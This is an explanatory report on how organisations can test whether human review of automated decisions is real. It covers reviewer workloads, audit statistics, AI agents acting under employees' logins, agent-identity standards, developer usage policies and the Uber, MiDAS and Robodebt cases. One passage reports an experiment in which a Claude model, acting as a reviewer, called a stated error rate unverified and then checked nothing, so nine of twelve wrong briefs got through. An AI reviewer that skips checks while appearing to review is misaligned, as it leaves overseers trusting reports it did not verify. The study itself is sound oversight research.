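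Comparing reviewers with one another can't detect a whole team that has stopped reviewing, because everyone's rate will be equally low. Comparing the team with its own past can help. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software development. It studied 802 developers at a company that set out to double its output with AI, and where colleagues review one another's proposed code changes. As output rose, the load per reviewer roughly doubled, and the share of changes reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half.

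The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so a manager watching only that figure would have missed the decline in human review. The company had meanwhile introduced automated reviewers for most changes, and these may have caught some of the errors. Code is also quite different from insurance claims. A reviewer who approves without commenting may still have read carefully. The study is still a good reason to track how many reviews include a comment, because that number changed while the share of reversed changes did not.

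### What happens when reviewers trust a false error rate

Organisations often tell reviewers how accurate a system is, and an incorrect accuracy figure can do a lot of damage. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tested this with AI models as reviewers instead of people. A Claude model checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures about three companies. Some briefs contained one wrong figure. The model could look up figures in the companies' official filings, and Lijo counted how often it did.

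In the main comparison, 30% of the briefs contained an error. Lijo gave the reviewer the same 40 briefs with different information:

| What the reviewer was told about the error rate | Reviews with no lookup | Briefs that still had a wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (true) | 0 of 40 | 0% |
| 3% (false) | 29 of 40 | 22.5% |

Nine of the 12 wrong briefs got through review. Across all versions of the test, the reviewer corrected the error in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the mistake. All 16 errors it missed were in reviews where it had not looked up such a line. Warning the reviewer to treat the stated accuracy as unverified barely helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, it described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

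Lijo had told the reviewer to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours of later work. By that count, checking all nine figures saves time overall only if more than 4.5% of briefs are wrong, so a reviewer that relied on the 3% figure had a good reason not to check. The result comes from one model following explicit time estimates and isn't direct evidence about people, but it does apply to the many organisations that now use AI to check AI. It also suggests logging which documents a reviewer opened, since a log of decisions alone would not have shown why the errors got through.

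Some seeded errors were also easier to catch than others. The reviewer caught 89% of errors in which a figure came from the wrong company, which left a visible duplicate in the brief, but only 44% to 67% of other kinds. A test made up of easy errors would have overstated the reviewer's ability.

### How many clean audits before skipping review?

If a system is accurate enough, checking every output wastes time. Lijo uses a standard statistical rule to work out how much evidence an organisation needs first. Let q be the highest error rate it would tolerate. If the true rate were q, the chance of auditing k cases and finding no errors would be (1 − q)^k. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below q, the organisation needs enough audits to bring that chance down to 5%:

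(1 − q)^k ≤ 0.05, which gives k ≈ 3/q

A tolerable error rate of 1% requires about 300 audits in a row without an error. The limit in Lijo's experiment was 4.5%, which requires about 67. If the audits find one error, the organisation needs about 474 audits in total, with no second error, to meet the 1% limit.

The formula needs a value for q, which Lijo derives by weighing the time spent checking against the time lost to missed errors. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it causes ten hours of work later, checking stops being worthwhile when fewer than 0.85% of outputs are wrong. Showing that the error rate is below that level requires 352 audits that find no errors. For decisions about people, this calculation can easily favour the organisation. An insurer that wrongly refuses to pay £2,340, for example, saves money while the policyholder bears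 the loss. The calculation therefore has to count the harm a missed error does to the person affected.

The rule also assumes that auditors catch every error. If they catch only 80%, the organisation needs about 375 audits instead of 300. An average error rate can also hide a higher rate in one group. Perhaps only ten of the 300 clean audits concern people who applied in a second language, and ten audits can't rule out an error rate of 25% for that group. The organisation has to repeat the audits after any significant change to the model, the rules or the people it deals with.

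Passing this test would justify skipping review only on grounds of accuracy. Without review, the decisions would be solely automated, and the people affected would still have whatever legal rights apply to such decisions.

### Does requiring human review make bad systems look acceptable?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Most of the research he found suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies ask. He argues that the policies make things worse because they let governments adopt faulty or controversial systems on the grounds that a human will catch the mistakes. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the employee who clicked "approve".

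Green wants agencies to justify each system in writing before they use it, with evidence that it improves human decisions and that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the system without approval. He doesn't want to remove humans or ban all algorithms, but he thinks agencies shouldn't use a system that violates fundamental rights or is unreliable, even with a human reviewer.

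The European Union paper accepts much of this. It cites Green, warns that relying on human operators alone risks legitimising defective systems, and supports public evaluation before a system goes into use. It also says unlawful systems should be prohibited outright. But it argues that review can work if organisations give reviewers enough time, training and information, and don't punish them for overriding the system. It calls for standard measures of how well reviewers perform.

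Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, take a similar position. They name four things on which effective oversight depends:

- epistemic access, meaning that the reviewer can find out what they need to know about the case and the system;
- causal power, meaning that they can change what happens;
- self-control, which a tired or overloaded reviewer may lack;
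- fitting intentions, meaning that they are actually trying to prevent harm.

They add that organisations can make oversight effective only by repeatedly testing and improving it, for example by measuring whether reviewers detect and override wrong outputs.

Neither document reports an experiment in which reviewers who met all these conditions caught most errors, so neither meets Green's demand for evidence. His evidence doesn't show that review fails everywhere, though, and an agency could use seeded cases and blind review to test its own reviewers before relying on them. If a benefits office finds that its staff catch only 20% of wrong suspensions, it shouldn't present their approval as a safeguard.

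Requiring a person to approve every case may also be a mistake. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that having to click "approve" on each decision doesn't make someone an overseer, and that a person who monitors the system with real power to intervene may do more good. Ghanem similarly predicts that at high volume, auditing a sample will catch more errors than approving every case, but nobody has tested this directly. Ghanem would allow sampling only where the organisation can quickly undo a mistake, which might include a wrongly blocked payment card but would exclude an eviction.

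## What changes when AI agents or general-purpose models decide?

Most of the systems described so far do one job in a fixed place, such as a hiring platform that rejects applicants below a threshold. An AI agent, or a general-purpose assistant that a company bought for writing emails, can do a different job every hour. The definition of an unreviewed decision stays the same, but an agent's records can look like a person's work, and sometimes there is no record of a decision.

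Suppose a recruiter has 400 applications for a customer service job and asks an AI assistant to find the best 20. The recruiter reads those 20 carefully, invites eight people to interview and rejects the other 12. The assistant then sends rejections to the remaining 380 applicants. No person read those 380 applications, so their rejections were solely automated, even though the recruiter would probably say sincerely that they had chosen whom to interview.

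### Acting through an employee's login

The assistant works in the recruiter's browser, where the recruiter is already logged in to the recruitment system. The system therefore records all the assistant's actions under the recruiter's name.

An ordinary script could have rejected the 380 without opening their files, and a check for unopened cases would have found those cases. The assistant, however, has to open every application to process it. If it takes 20 seconds on each, the log shows the recruiter's login opening 400 files in just over two hours. The service-account share and the unopened share are both zero, so an auditor who relied on them would conclude that the recruiter had looked at every application.

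The capacity test still works. At three minutes per application, a proper review of all 400 takes 20 hours. If the recruiter had four hours for this vacancy, the coverage ratio is 0.2, regardless of what the log contains. The employer has to get the recruiter's hours from a roster or calendar, because the login's active hours now include the assistant's. It can also look for nearly identical intervals between files, or for activity on the login while the recruiter was in a meeting.

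Some agents connect through OAuth instead, a widely used standard that lets a program act with a user's permission without knowing the password. An extension to OAuth distinguishes impersonation, where the recruitment system receives only the recruiter's identity, from delegation, where it also receives the identity of the program acting for them. Delegation helps an auditor only if the recruitment system logs both identities, which it can't do if its log has a single "user" field.

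### A decision spread over many steps

The assistant's own history is more informative than the recruitment system's log, but it may not contain a step called "reject". It might look like this:

| Step | What the assistant does | Applicants who drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turns the job advert into criteria, and changes "experience preferred" to "at least two years' experience" | None yet |
| 2 | Opens the CVs, and can't extract any text from 14 scanned ones | 14 |
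| 3 | Summarises each of the other 386 in three lines | None yet |
| 4 | Sets aside everyone whose summary doesn't show two years' experience | 210 |
| 5 | Ranks the remaining 176 and keeps the top 20 | 156 |
| 6 | Gives the recruiter the shortlist | None |

The status "rejected" appears in the database only when the assistant sends the emails. By then, 14 people have already been ruled out because of a file format, and 210 because the assistant misread one word in the advert. Some of those 210 may have had the experience, but the three-line summary may have left it out.

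An auditor can work backwards from each rejected applicant, because a search for the word "decision" would find nothing. The auditor finds the last step at which the applicant was still being considered, identifies what removed them, and checks whether a person examined that removal before the rejection email went out.

The employer can't reliably reconstruct the history by running the request again, because a language model can give different answers to the same request. A second run might produce different criteria and a different shortlist. So the employer has to save the criteria, summaries and ranking as they are produced, along with the usual decision record. If it saves only the final list of 20, it can't tell an applicant whether they were eliminated at step 2 or step 5.

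### Screening without a purchase or a launch

A hiring platform normally comes with a contract, a project manager and a launch date, any of which can prompt someone to update the inventory. Here the employer bought the assistant a year ago, and the inventory correctly describes it as a writing tool. On Wednesday, a day after writing emails, it rejected 380 people, though nobody had installed anything or changed a setting.

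The technical searches don't help much either, because the company has approved both the assistant and its provider. The selection rule exists only in the recruiter's conversation with the assistant, which the recruiter may delete. Next month, a colleague may fill a similar vacancy entirely by hand.

For general-purpose tools, the employer would learn more by asking at the end of each recruitment round how the team got from 400 applicants to 20 than by asking once a year which systems a department uses. Requiring recruiters to save in the hiring file any request they made to an assistant would also help. Counting outcomes still works, since 380 rejections within a few minutes stand out whichever tool produced them.

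### Separating the agent from the person

The first remedy is for the employer to give the assistant its own account, block it from using the recruiter's session, and record which model version it uses. The account should also have narrower permissions than the recruiter's. For example, the assistant might be able to read applications and propose a status, while only an employee's account can make the status final.

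The employer also needs a record of who delegated what. For the 400 applications, the record would contain the recruiter's identity, the exact request, the time, the files the assistant could open and the actions it could take. If the assistant passes part of the job to a second agent, the record needs a separate entry for that agent that refers to the original entry.

Each action then needs a link back to the request. A request identifier can provide that link, just as a case identifier joins the logs of separate systems. With it, an auditor can trace one rejection email back to the recruiter's original words.

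These records show what the agent did, but the recruiter can still approve all 380 proposed rejections with one click. To judge what the recruiter contributed, the employer also has to record what the recruiter changed and why.

### The CHAP protocol

In June 2026, Shahid, Suttie and Black of the company Brightbeam AI published *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, which defines a format that covers most of this. Every participant in a shared workspace has an identifier with a type, such as "human", "agent" or "service", and an agent's identifier can include its version. Participants exchange structured messages, such as a task assignment or an approval. A program called the coordinator checks each message against the workspace's rules and adds those it accepts to an append-only log.

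The paper includes a sample log for one customer's refund. Its 15 entries run from a supervisor's assignment to the final message, and include a question from the agent, a human edit, two votes on a credit and the payment. No single entry is "the decision", but each one has a type and a sender, so an auditor can pick out the human contributions without reading the whole log.

CHAP's most useful feature for this purpose is its record of edits. If a reviewer changes an agent's output, the log can store the original, the exact changes, the result and the reason. An optional field, "intent_preserved", records whether the reviewer only reworded the output or replaced the decision. Shahid and colleagues point out that without this field, both kinds of edit produce identical records. The two kinds also point to different repairs, because frequent rewording means that the agent reaches the right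 decision but expresses it badly, while frequent replacement means that its judgement is poor.

Counting changes in wording as overrides can greatly inflate the override rate. Suppose the assistant drafts a decision and a short letter for each of the 400 applicants, and the recruiter edits 30 of these drafts. Counting every edit gives an override rate of 7.5%. If 25 of the edits only soften the wording of a rejection, the recruiter changed five decisions, and the rate is 1.25%.

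However, somebody has to fill in the field correctly, which can be hard, and CHAP doesn't enforce any meaning for it. In the paper's example, a reviewer makes a reply to an unhappy customer warmer and adds that they have requested a goodwill credit. The record lists this edit as preserving the original intent, although a request for money looks a lot like a new decision. An employer could avoid the ambiguity by storing the outcome in a separate field and counting how often it changes.

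CHAP can also record that an output was not reviewed. In the paper's example rule for normal operation, high-stakes tasks get a full review. For other tasks, the level of review depends on the agent's stated confidence: below 0.70 means a full review, from 0.70 to 0.85 a spot check, and anything higher may go through with sampling or no review. The log stores the choice and the reason for it, so an auditor would find a "skip" entry instead of having to infer from a missing record that the review was skipped.

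The rule would be a bad one for recruitment because the confidence figure comes from the model, and Shahid and colleagues say that CHAP doesn't check whether such figures are accurate. If the assistant reports 0.9 for most of its rejections, most rejected applicants will get no review, and the log will record this.

Other gaps affect the evidence of human review:

- The minimal version of CHAP doesn't include review at all. An employer has to add the review module, whose listed functions are requesting a review, approving, rejecting, overriding, abstaining and escalating. None of them records when the reviewer opened the file.
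- An assistant can operate the workspace for its user. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user asks Claude Desktop to add them to a workspace as its human owner. The resulting log is the same as if the user's own software had sent the messages, so an entry from a "human" may still come from an assistant.
- CHAP can't detect a person who approves without reading, as Shahid and colleagues acknowledge.

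Optional digital signatures reduce the second problem, as long as the assistant can't use the recruiter's signing key. The employer could also ask the recruiter to authenticate again before approving a batch of rejections, as CHAP suggests for sensitive operations.

CHAP is a draft, version 0.2. Its developers have written two implementations that pass the same tests, but they list an independent implementation and workplace trials as future work. They also haven't settled how an append-only log can comply with a person's right to have their data erased. An employer doesn't need to adopt the protocol to copy its best parts, which are the typed identities, the link from each task to whoever assigned it, and the separate treatment of rewording and replacement.

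### The state of agent identity standards

No common standard yet exists for identifying agents and recording whom they act for. The main US effort is at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). NIST (2026) asked for comments by 2 April on how to identify, authorise and audit agents, and on non-repudiation, which means that whoever took an action can't credibly deny it later.

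The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, in the programme of the identity conference Identiverse. The programme also mentions a planned demonstration project. That project is still at an early stage. On its web page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), NCCoE is still asking for comments to help determine the project's scope and whether a demonstration is the right approach.

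NIST has begun a series of blog posts, including Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) in August and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) in October. In a post based on the public comments, NIST observes that many of the weaknesses in how organisations handle agents' identities have been problems in identity management for decades. This is fairly good news for employers, because separate accounts and narrow permissions are established practice and don't depend on a new standard.

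The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many internet standards, is also working on the problem. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes it as a recurring theme at the IETF's 127th meeting. It came up in the OAuth group, in a group on identities for programs that span several systems, and in an exploratory session on tracing what agents do under delegated authority. Flanagan also asks how identifying an agent affects the person it acts for. If the recruiter's agent presents the same identifier to every website it visits, outsiders could track the recruiter's work. The employer could give outside systems a pseudonym and keep the recruiter's name in its own log.

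McConvey (2026) reports in *Agents are going rogue* that organisations including GLEIF, which oversees a global system of company identifiers, and FIDO, the alliance behind passkeys, are building ways to verify agents and obtain a person's approval. A fingerprint check could prove that the recruiter was present when the rejections went out, but not that the recruiter had read them.

Governments have the same problem with their own agents. In August, the US intelligence official Doug Cossa said that federal agencies had no shared system for establishing an AI agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

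### What the developers' policies require

The companies that develop general-purpose models also set rules for their customers. The current rules of three major developers are in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024). All three cover employment, but they describe the human's role differently:

| Developer | Date | Wording | What the human has to do |
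|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In force since 20 November 2026 | Prohibits "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" | Review, which the policy doesn't define |
| Anthropic | In force since 12 November 2026 | "A qualified person must meaningfully review a High-risk AI Recommendation" | Review it before use, with authority to change it and the training or experience to evaluate it |
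| Google | Last modified 17 December 2024 | Prohibits "automated decisions that have a material detrimental impact on individual rights without human supervision" | Supervise, which the policy doesn't define |

Anthropic's wording is closest to the legal idea of meaningful human involvement. Its list of high-risk uses includes "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates". If the assistant was Claude, the recruiter broke the policy, because nobody reviewed the 380 rejections before they took effect. The employer also had to tell all 400 applicants clearly that it had used AI.

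The same recruiter could argue more easily that they complied with the other policies. OpenAI prohibits unreviewed decisions, transactions and "other steps" that materially affect someone's interests, which clearly covers a rejection. The recruiter could claim that reading the shortlist was a review, but the claim is weak because the 20 people on the shortlist are not the people who were rejected. Google's term, "supervision", is vaguer still, and a recruiter who started the task and glanced at the result could say that they had supervised it. OpenAI also has an undated page for users of its ChatGPT agent, *Using Operator in line with our policies*, that prohibits automated decisions in sensitive areas without "human involvement", and the recruiter was certainly involved.

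Anthropic's rules have exceptions that could change the answer. They don't apply to internal summaries or analysis that aren't the final recommendation, so the recruiter could have asked for 400 summaries and then chosen the shortlist personally. They also don't apply when the model follows a fixed rule without exercising judgement, such as removing applicants who ticked "no driving licence". No human has to review certain decisions that are entirely in a person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a benefit. This last exception doesn't cover partial payments. It also doesn't cover invitations to interview, because it doesn't include employment decisions.

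The employment rules probably cover more than they did a year earlier. Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, which announced the previous version, limited the high-risk requirements to outputs that consumers see and excluded dealings between businesses, so a recruiter could have argued that a shortlist was an internal document and therefore exempt. The current requirements apply to anyone who uses Claude for an employment recommendation, although Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the changes as clarifications.

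In criminal justice, Anthropic forbids the use even with a reviewer. The ban covers suggesting whether to grant or revoke conditional release, so California's parole agents couldn't ask Claude for the kind of recommendation their current software makes. Anthropic can agree to different terms with some government customers, and OpenAI and Google also allow exceptions to their rules.

The policies bind the developer's customers and users, and a company that breaks them can lose access to the model, but only if the developer notices the violation. None of the three policies gives a rejected applicant a way to ask for a review.

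### What a developer can observe

Until November 2022, OpenAI required customers to register the applications they built on its models. According to the policy's change log, it replaced registration with automated and manual monitoring. Google's help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, also describes a combination of automated systems and human review, and Anthropic has a team that monitors use. These methods mainly cover what customers send and what the models return.

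Reading millions of private conversations would be impractical and intrusive, so Anthropic built a system called Clio, which it described in December 2024. Clio uses a language model to extract a few features from each conversation, such as the task. It groups similar conversations, writes a description of each group that leaves out private details, and arranges the groups into a hierarchy. Analysts see the groups and their sizes, so they might learn what share of users ask for help screening job applicants without seeing any applicant's CV.

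This type of analysis can pick up rare behaviour. For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic used the Anthropic Insights tool to study 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.01% of US conversations asked whom or what to vote for, and about 0.002% broke its election rules. At that rate, a sample of 250,000 would contain about five violations. But while the text of a conversation can show that a request for a fake campaign message breaks a rule, it can't show whether a request to rank 400 applicants does. That depends on whether anyone reviews the result, which happens after the conversation or outside it.

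The midterms figures also come from Anthropic's consumer app, whereas companies usually connect their own software to a model through a programming interface. In September 2025, Anthropic's Economic Index report classified 77% of the business use it sampled from its interface as automation, compared with about half of the use in its app. "Automation" here means that a customer delegates a task with little back-and-forth, so the 77% could include employers who read every result as well as employers who read none.

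Hiring software can also split the work so that no single request to the model looks like a rejection. It might send one CV at a time and ask for a score from 0 to 100. If 400 people apply, the model's developer sees 400 requests for a score. The employer's software then rejects applicants who score below 60 and emails them, which the developer doesn't see.

Some use is invisible to the developer even at that level:

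- **Zero-retention contracts.** Some business customers negotiate terms under which the developer doesn't keep their requests and the model's answers. Automated checks may still run as each request arrives, but nobody can go back later and look for a pattern.
- **Cloud resale.** A customer can use a model through a cloud company, which may handle the request without passing the text to the developer. Anthropic's policy covers these customers, but that doesn't give it their data. OpenAI requires prior approval for platforms that let others use its models directly. A hiring product that merely has a model inside it doesn't need approval on that ground.
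- **Open-weight models.** Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own machines. The developer receives no requests at all and has no account to suspend.

Published usage data therefore can't show how many unreviewed decisions people make with these models. One developer's figure may be low only because its customers use routes that the data doesn't cover.

### Who could know that nobody read the applications?

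The developer and the employer each have part of the evidence about the 380 rejections:

| Question | Developer | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| What did the recruiter ask for, and what came back? | Yes, if the text reaches it and it keeps it | Only if it saved the conversation, which is unlikely if the recruiter used a personal account |
| Did 380 people receive rejections? | Only if the assistant sent them | Yes |
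| Did anyone read their applications first? | Usually not | Yes, if its logs separate the recruiter from the assistant |
| Do other employers do the same? | Partly, from grouped data | No |

Developers can see slightly more with an agent than with a chatbot, because the agent's actions pass through the model. If the recruiter receives the shortlist at 16:20 and the assistant rejects everyone else at 16:22, the developer has good evidence that nobody read 380 applications in between. But the developer can't rule out that a colleague read them all the week before.

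Only developers can see the same practice across thousands of employers, and they could reasonably do more with the requests they already see. When a user asks an assistant to pick 20 of 400 applicants, the assistant could point out that the other 380 still need a human review. A developer could also ask its largest screening customers for their override rates. But to verify the reviews itself, a developer would need access to its customers' personnel systems and applicants' files, which would be a serious intrusion. The employer can do this check more easily because it already has the data, and it also has the legal duty.

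The two sets of records are easy to connect if the employer prepares for it. Programming interfaces commonly return an identifier with each response. If the hiring software saves that identifier in the applicant's decision record, with the request and response, an auditor can match a rejection to the specific model output. Under a zero-retention contract, the employer's copy may be the only one, so the employer has to save the request and response when the model responds.

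## What do complaints, appeals and outside investigations reveal?

People affected by a decision also have evidence about it. A driver whose account is closed overnight knows whether anyone phoned first, whether the message gave a reason, and whether that reason was true. In several of the largest known cases, affected people objected to automated decisions long before the organisation stopped making them.

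### The French drivers' complaint against Uber

Uber drivers can't earn anything through Uber while their accounts are deactivated. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint, which the organisation extended in 2021, covered the information Uber gave drivers, its transfers of their data outside the EU, and automated decisions to disconnect them. The Dutch data protection authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

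Requests for data came before the investigation. Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, says the Swiss digital rights group PersonalData.io helped the drivers seek data about the algorithmic decisions affecting their work. CNIL's *UBER* (2024) says the complaint was about drivers' difficulty in exercising their rights. The Dutch regulator fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 over its transparency towards drivers. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023) lists several faults, including that Uber offered drivers its guidance notes only in English, which would be of little use to drivers who read only French.

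The regulator imposed a second fine, of €290 million, in July 2024 for the data transfers. On 21 August 2026, about six years after the complaint, it announced the fine of €824,990,000 for automated decisions.

### What the regulator found and what Uber disputes

The decision covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking a detour to raise the fare or accepting a trip without intending to complete it. Low customer ratings could also lead to a suspension and, if they persisted, to permanent deactivation. CNIL reports that the Dutch regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

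Uber disagrees with parts of this account:

| Issue | Dutch regulator | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud | Software suspended drivers automatically | Suspensions were usually brief, and a person reviewed any permanent deactivation |
| Low ratings | Software sometimes deactivated drivers permanently | It never automated permanent deactivation |
| Number of drivers | Has published no total | 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over ratings in 2021 |
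| Current practice | Uber has stopped the violations | Its policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions |

The two accounts are compatible on suspected fraud. A driver could have lost several days' income to an automatic suspension before any employee considered whether to make it permanent. Uber said that suspensions were usually brief, which affects how much harm they did but not who decided on them.

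The accounts of low ratings contradict each other. Decision records could resolve the contradiction if they show, for each of the 126 drivers, which login made the deactivation final and whether an employee had opened the file. Uber's current policies can't resolve it, especially as the company told the Associated Press that the regulator had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" (quoted in ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026).

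Uber cites a count of 126 drivers to argue that the fine is disproportionate. Dividing the fine by 126 gives about €6.5 million per driver, but that count covers only one of the five years and excludes temporary suspensions. The regulator based the fine on turnover rather than the number of drivers. PPC Land, a trade publication, calculates that the fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, below the legal maximum of 4%.

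Uber has appealed, and the EDPB reported on 8 October 2026 that there was no final court decision, so the amount could still change. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then.

It is unclear what evidence convinced the regulator that no person took part. The public summaries cite no logs, staff interviews or internal documents, and neither side had published the full decision when The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* appeared in August.

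### How judges tested an earlier claim of human review

In a separate case, decided by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in April 2023, Uber had permanently deactivated four drivers for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber told the court that software first looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team then made the decision. Internal protocols required them to consider other facts as well as the software's information.

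The court accepted that a person had genuinely taken part in only one of the four decisions, in which Uber had interviewed the driver before the deactivation. For the other three, Uber didn't explain how its employees had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* says Uber claimed its team in Kraków had investigated every case manually. However, the court had no examples or figures for drivers the team had spoken to between a temporary block and a final decision. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* summarises the court's view of these reviews as "only a symbolic act".

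The drivers therefore won without a log proving that nobody had opened their files. Lack of contact is fairly weak evidence by itself, because an employee can study trip records carefully without phoning the driver. But Uber had its team's records and good reason to produce them. Notes from the investigations would have helped its case, as would the number of flagged drivers the team had cleared.

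The court also ordered Uber to explain the automated decisions. That October, a lower court found that Uber had not complied. The penalty grew by €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System). If a claimant's information didn't match an employer's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire and could make a finding of fraud if the claimant didn't reply. Many people never saw the questionnaire because it went to an online account they had stopped using. They faced penalties of up to four times the alleged overpayment, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

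Claimants sued in April 2015, and in August the agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone. It later reviewed 22,427 of the automated findings and concluded that 93% did not involve fraud. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

The agency had warning signs well before its review. In 2016 the state's Auditor General reported that most calls to the agency's phone lines had gone unanswered. Many of those callers must have had ordinary questions, but the agency couldn't find out how many were disputing an accusation without answering their calls. MiDAS must also have stored which questionnaires had no reply, since it acted on the missing replies. A high share of them should have prompted somebody to check whether the messages were reaching people.

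### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt, which began in 2015, compared the earnings people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't provide payslips or similar proof, the system could spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculate a debt from the result.

This method fails when income varies. For example, a student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. The year's income is A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight. The system therefore counts A$500 of income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$6,500 in total, although the student earned nothing in that period.

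Many people began complaining publicly in late 2016, but the government kept relying on averaging until November 2019. In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people.

According to the Royal Commission's 2023 report on the scheme, government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful, and from early 2017 members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't challenge those rulings in court, and it kept using the method on everyone else. The tribunal didn't normally publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt were unlikely to hear about the rulings.

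### Complaints, appeals and access requests as indicators

An organisation can notice such problems earlier if it links each complaint to the decision record. Complaints teams often sort cases by product or branch, which is useful for customer service but not for finding a faulty rule. If each case includes the decision's identifier, the team can also sort cases by the process, model version and rule that produced the outcome.

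| Source | What to calculate | What it may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Complaints per 1,000 decisions, for each process and rule version | A new rule or setting is harming people |
| Wording of complaints | Share that mention an instant refusal, no contact or no reason | Nobody reviewed the case |
| Appeals | Share of decisions appealed, share of appeals that succeed, and the reason for each reversal | Many decisions have the same fault |
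| Access requests | Share for which staff can show who reviewed the decision and what they examined | The review didn't happen, or nobody recorded it |

A small increase in complaints may be due to chance. If a bank normally receives 20 complaints a month about frozen accounts, 24 in one month is not unusual. But 38 would occur by chance in fewer than one month in 1,000, assuming that the complaints are independent and the number of freezes hasn't changed. If the bank receives that many, it should look at what else changed that month.

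Access requests are useful in a different way, because someone has to retrieve the evidence to answer them properly. When a driver asks whether a person took part in a suspension, the privacy team may look up the reviewer's notes or copy a sentence from the company's policy. The organisation should count how often staff can cite only the policy. Uber had much the same problem in the Amsterdam court, where it could describe its procedure but not show how its employees had applied it to three of the drivers.

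A long delay in answering is harder to interpret, because it may mean that nobody can find the record or only that the privacy team is understaffed.

### Why these signals undercount the problem

People can't complain about an automated decision if they don't know software made it. Job applicants rejected by screening software may assume that a recruiter preferred someone else. In a survey by the Dutch regulator, reported by PPC Land, nearly two in five residents didn't know they can ask for a person to step in when software makes a decision about them.

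Notices can also discourage a challenge by leaving the accusation unclear, which makes it hard to dispute, or by presenting the decision as final. According to BDK Advokati, three of the four drivers in the Amsterdam case received messages that didn't specify what they had done wrong. Uber also told all four that the decision was final and that they could not get their accounts back.

People who suspect that a decision was automated may have to prove it before they can learn how the decision was made. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the Amsterdam rulings, explains that the court limited the right to learn a decision's logic to solely automated decisions. A driver may therefore have to show that nobody meaningfully reviewed the case, although the company has most of the evidence. Metikoš prefers a broader reading and points out that Austria's regulator granted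 a request to learn a decision's logic in 2020 without finding that the decision was fully automated. The drivers could still ask for their personal data, but the data might not reveal how the software used it.

Few people appeal over small sums, as Cigna's estimate of 5% suggests. People who are ill, in debt or about to lose their home may not appeal even when the sum is large. So a process can have few complaints because it works well or because the people it affects are unlikely to complain.

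### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Appeals also come from an unrepresentative group. Suppose a benefits agency stops 10,000 payments in a year, 400 people appeal, and the tribunal rules in favour of 240 of them. The reversal rate is 60%, but the appeals don't reveal how many of the 10,000 decisions were wrong. All four rows below are consistent with them, if the tribunal is always right:

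| Wrong decisions among the 10,000 | Appeals by people wrongly stopped | Appeals by people correctly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 240 of 500 (48%) | 160 of 9,500 (1.7%) |
| 3,000 (30%) | 240 of 3,000 (8%) | 160 of 7,000 (2.3%) |
| 6,000 (60%) | 240 of 6,000 (4%) | 160 of 4,000 (4%) |
| 8,000 (80%) | 240 of 8,000 (3%) | 160 of 2,000 (8%) |

The reversal rate equals the error rate only in the third row, where both groups are equally likely to appeal. Usually, people with a good case are more likely to appeal, so the true error rate is lower than 60%. But it could be higher if many of the wrongly stopped people were too ill to appeal or never received the letter.

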